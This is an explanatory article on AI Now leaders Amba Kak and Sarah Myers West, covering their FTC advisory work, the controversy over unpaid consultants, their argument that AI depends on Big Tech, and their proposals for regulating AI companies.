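# Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West: Advising Lina Khan's FTC and Leading AI Now

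## Their role at the FTC and their return to AI Now

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are technology policy researchers who lead the AI Now Institute (AI Now), a US research and advocacy organisation founded in 2017. From November 2021 until about the end of 2022, both were senior advisors on artificial intelligence at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. They then returned to AI Now and in April 2023 published *Confronting Tech Power*, a report on the power a few large companies hold over AI. Most of the public argument about their time at the FTC concerns the terms on which the agency took on outside experts, and much less concerns anything the two are known to have done there.

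### The agency, its chair and the institute

President Joe Biden appointed Lina Khan, who became chair of the five-member commission in June 2021 (The Washington Times, 2022). In *Questions for the Record*, Khan (2022) cited to senators the statute that lets the FTC act against "unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The part on competition protects markets from companies that abuse their position, and the rest protects people who deal with companies, which Khan read to include workers. One of her examples was the FTC's case charging Amazon with withholding tips from its delivery drivers, in which Amazon agreed to return more than $61 million. The agency can also write rules and order companies to hand over information for studies of their industry.

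AI Now studied the social effects of AI and was based at New York University. Meredith Whittaker, who had earlier started a research group at Google, co-founded it. Myers West co-wrote its 2018 report, when facial recognition seemed to be spreading unchecked. Local campaigns then pushed several cities to ban facial recognition, and in 2023 AI Now cited those bans as evidence that no use of AI is inevitable. Its researchers also tracked the use of automated systems in housing, credit and health care, where errors and discrimination can leave people without a home or a loan.

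Kak trained in law in India and at Oxford, advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality (the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike), and then worked on policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. At AI Now she was director of global policy and wrote on algorithmic accountability and the regulation of biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other bodily traits. Myers West has a doctorate in communication from the University of Southern California. She studied labour, the accountability of online platforms, and the technology industry's history and political economy (who owns it, who profits, and how that shapes what it builds).

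### The appointments of November 2021

Khan announced five appointments on 19 November 2021, four of them in technology. The FTC's announcement named Whittaker senior advisor on artificial intelligence "to the Chair" and Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, senior advisor on technology to the chair. It listed Kak and Myers West each as "Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence", without "to the Chair", although they later described the job as advising the chair's office. All four joined the Office of Policy Planning, which helps the commission with long-range policy. With the FTC's chief technology officer and its technologists, they made up an "informal AI Strategy Group" to offer "insight and advice on emerging technology issues". The fifth appointee, the economist John Kwoka, was to work on merger review.

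The announcement did not give the group authority to open a case or draft a rule. Reporters had to guess what it would do, and Bloomberg Law, in *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021), interpreted the hires as a likely sign of more attention to technologies such as facial recognition.

### What can be traced to them

Under a 1950 reorganisation plan, the commissioners together set the FTC's general policies, while the chair appoints and supervises most of the staff. Khan could therefore bring in Kak and Myers West without her colleagues' consent, but the two could not commit the agency to anything. Khan told the senators that outside experts "provide advice and opinions" and that managers inside the FTC oversee their work. That is legally correct, but it leaves open how much the advice counted, since a memo that a commissioner adopts in full may never become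 public.

The closest thing to a trace of their work at the FTC is a report that the agency sent to Congress in June 2022, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*. Congress had asked how AI could help find and remove fake reviews, hate crimes, child sexual abuse material and other harmful content. FTC staff replied mostly with a warning. According to *FTC* (2022), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the staff thought automated tools work well when detection needs no context, as with illegal goods for sale, and badly when it does, as with fraud. The staff added that such tools can worsen discrimination, that improving them gives companies a reason to collect more personal data, and that large technology companies can steer the research agenda. AI Now's researchers had similar worries, but that does not establish who wrote which parts of the report.

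The commissioners approved the report by four votes to one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022). In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, Khan (2022) thanked a staff member, Michael Atleson, as its main author and welcomed the growth of the agency's group of AI specialists, without naming any of them. Noah Phillips, who voted against it, called the result "a kind of literature review" and complained of its "quantity of self-reference". He and fellow commissioner Christine Wilson objected that it often cited the work and opinions of people then employed at the FTC, and that the staff had consulted no internet platforms. Khan had praised the staff for extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners. Both accounts can be true, because the staff could have interviewed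 these stakeholders without consulting any platforms.

In late 2023, Fox News reported that the FTC had credited advisers from AI Now in a 2022 report to Congress and in at least two website posts in 2023. The report to Congress is probably this one. Fox News did not name the advisers or describe what they contributed, so Kak or Myers West could plausibly have contributed, but how much is unknown.

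Other FTC actions in 2022 only coincided with their term. In July the agency sued to stop Meta from buying the company Within Unlimited and agreed to coordinate with the National Labor Relations Board. On 11 August it opened a rulemaking on "commercial surveillance", the collection and sale of data about people, according to JD Supra's *FTC Signals Increased Scrutiny of Technology Sector*. Workers were among the consumers the surveillance rules might protect, a subject close to Myers West's research. In September the agency issued a policy statement on gig work. Khan did not connect Kak or Myers West with any of these decisions when she described them to the Senate. In the introduction to their 2023 report, the two claimed no case or rule and wrote only that their time in government "helped clarify the path for the work ahead".

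### The dispute over unpaid consultants

On 1 August 2022 the FTC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, issued the *Audit of the FTC's Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022). His office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) summarised two complaints: the programme had no comprehensive system of controls, and the agency found and chose its unpaid experts "without uniformity and transparency". His proposed remedies were mostly paperwork: a written scope of work and an individual agreement for each person, and standard procedures for recruitment. In the summary, he described the FTC as open to "a variety of risks" but did not report that any consultant had made policy. The use of unpaid experts began late in the Trump administration and Khan expanded it in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022).

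Eight Republican senators went further on 18 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2022). Federal rules bar outside experts from making final decisions on substantive policy or doing the work of regular employees. The senators wrote that the FTC had put at least 14 unpaid consultants or experts in the office that helps develop its policy. They also quoted the inspector general, who thought the wording of several job justifications "approaches the proximity of a 'policy' function".

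In the FTC's written reply to the senators, Khan said that fourteen people had held unpaid positions in the Office of Policy Planning, but only nine of them were consultants or experts. Three more were staff on loan from other federal agencies, one was a Presidential Management Fellow (part of a government training scheme), and one was on a temporary assignment under a 1970 law on exchanging personnel. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, counted ten rather than nine in *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), a RealClearMarkets opinion piece that dates her reply to 9 September 2022. The tenth is probably Andrea Matwyshyn, a law and engineering professor who was not in the policy office's count because she worked in the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

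Khan argued that the office only "assists" the commission, that the law allows experts to work without pay if they waive it in writing, and that an expert may even lead a project if someone else makes the final decision. But she also quoted federal guidance that outside work is improper if it comes so close to the finished product that officials have nothing left to decide. Determining whether that happened would require seeing the memos and what officials did with them, not just the job descriptions. The senators had shown that the FTC's safeguards were thin, and Khan had shown that the arrangement was lawful on paper, but neither had established how much influence the advisors had.

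Steidler put more weight on the paperwork. He noted that one consultant was originally to "act as a visionary leader on economic issues", and that the FTC rewrote such descriptions before Congress saw them. But Khan told the senators that she was attaching the original forms as well as the amended summaries. He argued more convincingly that free labour lets an agency get around Congress's decision about how large it should be. He also linked the consultants to a fall between 2020 and 2022 in the share of FTC employees who thought their senior leaders were honest, but the agency also changed its chair and its direction in that period.

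House Republicans questioned the FTC about its use of unpaid consultants in a letter on 19 October 2022, which the House Oversight Committee announced in *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022). Murphy (2022) reported in *Khan defends use of unpaid consultants* that by December Khan had defended the practice to them without turning over every document they wanted. In January, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, obtained and published the FTC's records on the subject.

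None of this shows whether Kak or Myers West worked without pay. The FTC's hiring form for outside experts, Form 189 (*Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant*), has boxes for a salary and a daily rate, so having a form on file does not mean someone was unpaid. Senator Lee's office released a file of these forms, but its machine-readable text covers only Matwyshyn, whose salary is listed as zero, and does not give pay or duties for Kak or Myers West.

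According to a second-hand account from Fox News, the FTC first hired Kak and Myers West for technical and advisory work, with no mention of enforcement, and in August 2022 amended their job descriptions to include "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters". The new wording is fair evidence of what the agency wanted from them in their last months there, but weaker evidence about the earlier period, because officials wrote it in the month of the audit, when critics were already asking questions.

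### One network or many

The same Fox News article also carried the criticism that Khan's FTC drew its outside talent from a small circle of advocacy groups with the same donors. Besides Whittaker, Kak and Myers West, the agency had appointed at least two more AI Now staff, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur. Everyone on the institute's team page in late 2023 had advised the FTC at some point. Khan had been director of legal policy at the Open Markets Institute, which received money from the same foundations.

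AI Now did not respond to Fox News, and the FTC refused to comment. The American Economic Liberties Project, another group in the story, whose former head had also joined Khan's staff, did reply. It pointed to decades of people moving between government and big business, and said it was glad that this FTC was hiring people dedicated to its mission, "not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists". That is a reasonable answer to a charge of conflicting interests, since someone from AI Now had no employer in the technology industry to go back to. Federal ethics law also bars any consultant from matters that affect an employer's finances.

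This does little to answer the charge of narrowness, because an agency can avoid industry lobbyists and still hear from only one school of critics. On that charge, the donors matter less than how the FTC recruited. Khan wrote to the senators that the FTC did not advertise these positions and that its staff approached people whose expertise they already knew. Recruiting this way tends to bring in people who know one another.

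Fox News also hinted that the two still had influence at the FTC after they left. AI Now called for stricter rules on biometric data in April 2023, and about a month later the FTC adopted a policy statement on biometric information. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because Kak had worked on biometrics before she joined the agency, and a month is a short time to prepare a commission policy from scratch.

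### Back at AI Now

Kak and Myers West wrote in the AI Now Institute's 2023 report that OpenAI released ChatGPT "during the last month of our time at the FTC". The release was on 30 November 2022, and Kak completed her term in 2022 according to the AI Now Institute's biography *Amba Kak*, so she left between 30 November and the end of December. Myers West's departure can only be dated to around the end of 2022, because the only evidence for it is the word "our" in that quotation. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Amba Kak*, Kak joined AI Now in 2019 and became its executive director in 2022, which would leave almost no gap between the two jobs, but the article is a weak source for such a precise point.

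Myers West was managing director of AI Now in 2023. By July 2025 she and Kak were co-executive directors. Foundations funded the institute's work, and in late 2023 its website listed four donors: George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam established both the Omidyar Network and Luminate, so the four donors represent three sources of money.

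Kak has testified before Congress several times and served on the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, who won New York's mayoral election in November 2025. She also sits on the board of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the Signal messaging app. AI Now has grown since 2023, when its team was a handful of former FTC advisers. In October and November 2026, its *Press* page listed comments in the news from a chief AI scientist, a fellow for economic and national security policy and a fellow for data centres, on subjects including the midterm elections and a climate summit.

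On 19 October 2026 the institute co-hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York, which it and More Perfect Union advertised in *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*. More Perfect Union, an advocacy group, has received money from the Soros, Omidyar and Ford networks. The speakers included Mamdani, by then mayor; Khan, who had left the FTC; and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy. The crowd filled the balconies and cheered Khan, according to a Coda Story report that the institute posted. People who had complained in 2023 of a single network would have recognised much of the guest list, but the former circle of agency advisers was now campaigning in public.

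## The argument that AI depends on Big Tech

On 11 April 2023, a few months after leaving the FTC, Kak and Myers West published *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*. Whittaker and Calcaño helped with the research and editing. The report is 103 pages long, according to a notice from the standards body NISO, *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023). Its chapters cover large-scale models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4), competition, algorithmic audits, workplace surveillance, biometrics, trade agreements, the climate and rivalry with China. The recommendations are mainly for the United States.

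Its central claim, a heading in the executive summary, is "There is no AI without Big Tech." Kak and Myers West mean that AI relies on resources that a handful of companies own, chiefly Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. They call the concentration of economic and political power in those companies the core problem with AI, and treat errors and discrimination as the visible part of that problem. The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2021, Whittaker argued in the paper "The Steep Cost of Capture" that AI researchers depended on a few companies for data and computing, and compared this to the US military's influence over science, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*.

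### Three advantages

Companies that record what people search for, buy and post have an edge in making AI products for consumers. They widen this data advantage by acquiring other companies, and their wealth has let them become core infrastructure in health care, education and credit.

The advantage in computing power comes from economies of scale. A large model needs specialised chips, data centres to house them and scarce engineers, all of which cost less per unit for a company that already runs a huge cloud business. Most startups have to rent servers. Even Microsoft was short of them in early 2023, and the AI Now Institute cited a report that the company was rationing servers among its AI teams to keep enough for GPT-4.

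The geopolitical advantage comes from officials and executives describing AI companies as national assets in a contest with China and arguing that policy should boost them, never restrain them. This makes a proposal to curb Google sound like an attempt to weaken the United States.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Large-scale models need data, chips and staff that few companies can afford.
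2. A handful of companies own those inputs, and also the routes to customers, such as clouds and search engines.
3. Companies in that position can shut rivals out or absorb them.
4. Talk of a race with China shields the same companies from laws that would restrain them.
5. So nobody can properly check the harms of AI while their power stands.

### The cost of competing

The cost figures from 2023 now look tiny. In its chapter on large-scale models, the AI Now Institute put the computing cost of training PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, at $20 million, and the cost of running ChatGPT at $3 million a month. The ChatGPT figure was a rough estimate that computer scientist Tom Goldstein had posted on Twitter six days after ChatGPT's launch. He assumed that the servers were always busy and handled one request at a time.

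Kak and Myers West were right about the cost of building the best models. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The $1 billion figure is fifty times the estimate for PaLM. The two may not count the same things, but costs have clearly risen. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026), Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the full year.

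They were less right about data. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no search engine or social network, make two of the three strongest families of public models. Anyone with a web crawler could collect much of the text that language models learn from. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which FTC staff equated to about 112 million novels. But developers have used a large part of the public internet, as the staff noted, so companies that hold private writing may now have an advantage. And the 2023 claim was about consumer products, where a company that already has someone's email and calendar does start with an advantage.

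### "Open" models

In 2023 the technology industry was asking the European Union to regulate general-purpose AI lightly, partly for the sake of open-source developers. Kak and Myers West thought the word "open" was used too loosely. Often it meant only that customers could send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Those customers could build on the model but could not inspect it or keep it. OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method. Even when a developer publishes its code, they argued, training or running such a model at scale takes so much computing that users end up paying the same few companies. They pointed to Android, which Google runs more openly than Apple runs the iPhone, with similar results for revenue and control of the market.

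Since then, Chinese companies have released strong open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) anyone can download. The best of these are some months behind the strongest closed models. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The Republican chairs of two House committees said in a report that American companies use such models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

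Kak and Myers West expected that even if costs fell, Big Tech would keep a first-mover advantage and smaller businesses would struggle to enter. Cursor's maker can now start from a nearly state-of-the-art model without paying to train one or signing a contract with an American lab, which is a serious problem for that part of the argument.

It weakens the claim about computing less, because running the model still takes computing power. DoorDash also appears in the FTC staff report as a company that uses AI models through Amazon's cloud. If it ran a Chinese model on rented Amazon servers, an American lab would lose a sale, but Amazon would still be paid. The supply of free weights also depends on companies that can stop releasing them. Alibaba, itself a large cloud company, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Alibaba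 Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

### What the cloud companies got for their money

The best evidence on dependence comes from documents that Kak and Myers West did not have. In January 2024 the FTC, still under Khan, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over material on their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later, with the publicly reported sums:

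| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff used the term "circular spending" for this arrangement, in which a cloud company invests in a developer and gets much of the money back as payment for servers. By these figures, Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the server capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

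Besides customers, the investors gained equity and some rights to revenue, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, and at least one saw its deal as a "bridge" until its own models caught up. All three investors build competing models, as the FTC pointed out when it released the findings, so OpenAI and Anthropic were buying an essential input from companies that were also their shareholders and rivals.

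Switching cloud providers is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon rents out its AI chips only through its own cloud, so a developer that writes software for them has to rewrite some of it to switch to another cloud. Startups could also have trouble renting chips in the first place. One of the cloud companies wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods.

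The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal or had harmed competition. They studied only the three largest deals, using company documents up to September 2024. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted, and the British competition authority had investigated both of Anthropic's partnerships and closed the cases. Still, the contracts show dependence. In The Capitol Forum's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition with Jack Corrigan*, the researcher Jack Corrigan also argued that OpenAI was the company most likely to have managed alone, yet it chose to tie itself to an incumbent.

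Some of the ties have since loosened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In her 2026 testimony, Myers West listed OpenAI contracts worth $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out data centres, and a deal with Google. Oracle and CoreWeave have more than half of the $610 billion in the four contracts with stated values, and neither was on the 2023 list of Big Tech. The chip designer AMD agreed to let OpenAI take a 10 percent stake in AMD, so a big enough developer can bargain with its suppliers. AI at this scale still depends on a few very large suppliers, but they are no longer the same five companies.

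### Barnacles

Kak and Myers West wrote that AI startups "must be understood as barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". They meant that startups rent Big Tech's servers and generally compete with one another to be bought by a Big Tech company.

Kak and Myers West used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as their example of how an owner can shut out rivals. Few companies can afford to crawl and index the whole web, so smaller search engines license Bing's data. In March 2023, just after Microsoft had built GPT-4 into Bing, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was threatening to restrict this data for customers who used it in their own AI search tools. Microsoft was using its control of an input in one market to protect a product in another, as the argument predicts. But the example is weaker than Kak and Myers West made it sound. They wrote that Microsoft "began penalizing customers", while the headline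 they cited was about a threat. They also listed the example under computing power, although it concerns search data. FTC staff said a cloud company might limit computing power for its partner's rivals, but did not report a case of this.

There is more evidence that large companies absorb small ones. Between 2010 and 2019, the five Big Tech companies completed 616 acquisitions that they did not have to report to antitrust agencies in advance, according to an FTC study. In 2024, some of them absorbed startups without buying them. Microsoft hired the chief executive of Inflection, Amazon hired the head of Adept, and Google hired the co-founders of Character.AI. Such deals typically included a licence for the startup's technology.

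Anthropic went public instead of being acquired. It sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). A company of that size does not need Google to buy it. The prediction about acquisition was wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most important startups of 2023.

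The argument about renting servers has held up better. In November 2024 Amazon became Anthropic's "primary training partner" as well as its main cloud provider, and Anthropic committed to training future models on Amazon's chips. The share sale gives Anthropic more choice of supplier and could pay for data centres of its own. But $81 billion would cover only about six weeks of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend in 2026.

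### The race with China

Washington still talks about AI the way Kak and Myers West described. When Myers West testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, presented the hearing as partly about keeping the country "ahead of China" (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation*, 2026).

But the same rivalry now also leads to curbs on the companies, so security arguments no longer only protect them. At that hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members pressed for a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips out of China, which would cost American chipmakers sales, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a framework for the government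 to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, as Huamani reported in *Watch live* for the Associated Press.

The House chairs who complained about Chinese open-weight models wanted to bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to the big American labs and may protect the labs from competition, although the chairs also wanted more American open models.

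### Would more competition be safer?

The conclusion that nobody can check AI's harms while Big Tech remains powerful is too strong as worded, and the 2023 report contains counterexamples. Cities banned facial recognition, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and an Amsterdam court ruled against automated firing by ride-hailing companies, all while Big Tech's power was intact. A more modest claim, that concentrated power makes such checks harder to win and easier to weaken, fits these cases better.

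Someone who mainly fears dangerous models might object that it is safer to have so few companies able to build them. Three labs are easier to inspect than thirty, and a lab with a comfortable lead can spend longer testing. A regulator who wanted to stop a training run could go to a few cloud companies, which already see much of what their AI customers use. Open weights look worse from this point of view because nobody can recall them.

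Myers West replies that the few companies are racing anyway. She told Al Jazeera in September 2026, in an interview listed by the AI Now Institute, that an unregulated industry in a "race to the bottom" helps nobody. In her Senate testimony, she blamed the spending on data centres partly on concentration and partly on a perceived race among the leading companies. This is a good reply to the idea that concentration brings caution, but it does not show that a larger field would be more careful. A larger field might well race harder.

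A better reply is that officials are badly placed to threaten a supplier they cannot do without. Many governments relied on Big Tech for basic functions during the pandemic, and in 2017 a single failure at Amazon's cloud disrupted several hospital systems. But breaking up the cloud companies would also remove a convenient point of control. To replace it, regulators would need reporting duties for every large data centre, which competition alone would not create.

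### The argument since 2023

Kak and Myers West repeated their case on 3 June 2025 in *Artificial Power*, this time with Kate Brennan. They wrote that the list of key players had hardly changed in two years, and they stated their conclusion more firmly: without confronting the power of these companies, "we won't meaningfully be able to hold the industry accountable".

Kak and West gave more attention to how AI companies reach customers. When the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. They took this as a sign that even the most famous AI startup lacked a way to reach people at scale. In September 2025 the judge let Google keep Chrome, and AI Now complained that the court had stressed the importance of generative AI without properly examining who controls it.

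The boldest addition was the claim that AI was a bubble. According to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, OpenAI had lost $5 billion and was valued at $300 billion, and "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon". One chapter, *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), opened by calling AI an unproven technology "with little market demand". That claim now looks wrong, since more than a billion people use AI. By June 2026 Myers West herself told the Senate that AI companies' revenues were "quickly growing", though they were selling below cost. She cited Uber, which had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber plainly had demand for AI but doubted its value, and its chief operating officer said the expense was getting harder to justify.

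Their views on strategy also changed. In 2025, Kak said that AI Now had been "quite focused" on government policy, but that policy would fail "unless power is built from below", according to the AI Now Institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*.

By 2026 Myers West was also asking who would pay if the spending failed. In 2025 AI Now had argued that cloud companies were best placed to win, because developers pay them for computing whether or not the developers make a profit. In her Senate testimony the cloud companies look more exposed. Morgan Stanley expected AI companies to issue more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, some of it through separate legal entities that keep it off the big companies' balance sheets. Much of the construction depends on the future revenue of a few developers, and OpenAI alone had signed deals worth more than a trillion dollars.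 The cloud company that planned to resell its partner's unused servers could probably do so if one customer failed, but it would have no buyers if demand fell everywhere at once.

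## The rules they propose for AI companies

Kak and Myers West set four priorities for curbing the power of large technology companies. Companies should have to show that they are not doing harm, rather than leaving regulators and the public to discover it afterwards. Officials should stop handling privacy, competition and labour as separate subjects, because companies exploit the gaps between them. Campaigners should notice when industry has adopted a reform to weaken it, and change tactics. They should also look beyond legislation to workers and shareholders. The AI Now Institute's report gives the example of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, an order of nuns who used shareholder proposals to press Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to governments.

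### Six tools

The report's many recommendations rely mainly on six tools:

- Existing law: agencies apply the consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and competition laws they already have to AI.
- Proof of fitness: a company has to show that a product is fit for release before selling it, as makers of food and medicine do.
- Bright-line bans: a rule forbids a practice outright and does not weigh each case.
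- Data minimisation: the law limits how much personal data a company may collect or keep, which makes some AI systems impossible to build.
- Merger control: agencies block acquisitions that would add to a company's store of data, and the merging companies have to show that the deal will not harm competition.
- Duties on original developers: the company that trained a general-purpose model has to document its data and design choices, even if another company turns the model into a product.

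Kak and Myers West's main example of a practice to ban was emotion recognition at work, meaning software that infers what employees feel. They thought that it rests on pseudoscience and discriminates, and that employers should not probe workers' feelings for profit. The objection about profit would still hold if the software became accurate and fair, so it is the one that justifies a permanent ban. The European Union later adopted this rule in its AI Act, which has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), New York's City Council has passed a ban on personalised pricing, which uses personal data to set what each customer pays.

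Data minimisation and merger control work better for regulating advertising companies than frontier labs (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models). Labs trained their language models largely on public text, so a limit on recording what people click and buy would hardly have slowed them. Merger rules can miss hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection.

Privacy rules can even help the largest companies. Kak and Myers West's example was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of changes that Google promoted as protecting privacy. They expected it to deprive Google's competitors of data while Google went on collecting data directly from its own users. This is their strongest argument for having privacy and competition officials work together.

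### Existing law and a changing FTC

Kak and Myers West argued that claiming no law covers AI mostly helps industry, because it delays enforcement while legislators debate. The AI Now Institute cited a recent FTC blog post as evidence that the law already applied to generative AI. In the post, the FTC explained that it could act if someone used such a system for fraud, if a system caused substantial injury, or if a company made false claims about what its system could do.

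These powers come from the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives customers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decision, so the FTC can act against such a claim about an AI product without showing that the product was dangerous. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC therefore has to weigh injury against benefits in each unfairness case, and bright-line rules are meant to avoid that weighing.

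The FTC can also make a company destroy a model. In March 2022 it announced a settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The agency alleged that the companies had collected children's personal data without properly informing parents or getting their consent. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms they had built with it. Kak and Myers West were at the FTC by then, but nothing connects them with the case.

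Deletion deters companies better than a fine, because a company that only pays a fine keeps what it built. But the same order would be far harsher for a frontier lab, which might lose a model that cost $1 billion to train because a small part of the training data was unlawful. A judge might well find that disproportionate. WW settled, so it never tested the remedy's limits at trial.

An agency can enforce existing law without new legislation, but this also lets a new chair change course without legislators' approval. In 2025, under President Trump, the FTC removed at least three posts about AI by Khan's staff, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which relays a report by Wired. It removed "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" and "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" in August, and a post in favour of open-weight models in September. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC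 Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* noted that the agency gave no explanation. The FTC had already deleted more than 300 posts in March, most from Khan's term.

Companies read the FTC's posts to learn what it is likely to pursue, though deleting a post does not change the law. Kak and Myers West had relied on one to show that the FTC could police generative AI. The open-weights post even agreed with the Trump administration's AI plan.

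The FTC still brings cases over false claims. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an "active listening" marketing service that supposedly used AI (FTC, 2026).

The FTC has nearly reversed its position on discrimination. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may be breaking the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, as Rozen and Godoy reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026). Four years earlier, its staff had warned Congress that automated tools can worsen discrimination. The FTC also warns in the proposal against companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State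 Laws Won't Fly*. Kak and Myers West wanted the FTC to use the same statute against AI companies, but the agency is now using it against rules that some states have written for those companies.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government should not become "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026). Broad readings of the FTC's powers have backfired before. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children, and Congress responded by cutting back its authority (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026). A ban in a statute is harder to reverse than an agency's view of what is unfair, though someone must still be willing to enforce it.

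### The case against audits

Kak and Myers West wanted to "displace audits as the primary policy response to harmful AI". They had three main complaints.

Audits need a standard, but often none exists. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires audits for broad "systemic risks", and the consulting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods in place of the missing standard. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

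The work also falls on people with few resources. Independent auditors need time, money and access, and companies can withhold access. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on Facebook. Proposals to involve the communities that AI harms would require still more unpaid work from those communities.

Finally, audits suit the industry. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others launched their own internal audit tools. With Microsoft's support, Washington state passed a facial recognition law that required audits, while many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. The AI Now Institute argued that a company can treat such procedures as a cost of doing business without changing its business model.

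Kak and Myers West objected to audits without a legal standard or a consequence for failing. But they credited independent investigations such as *Gender Shades*, a study of bias in commercial facial analysis, with starting campaigns. They also approved of regulators examining a system to see whether it broke a specific law, as Australia's competition authority did with the hotel search site Trivago.

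### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed such an audit law, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, though American employers often treat one below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

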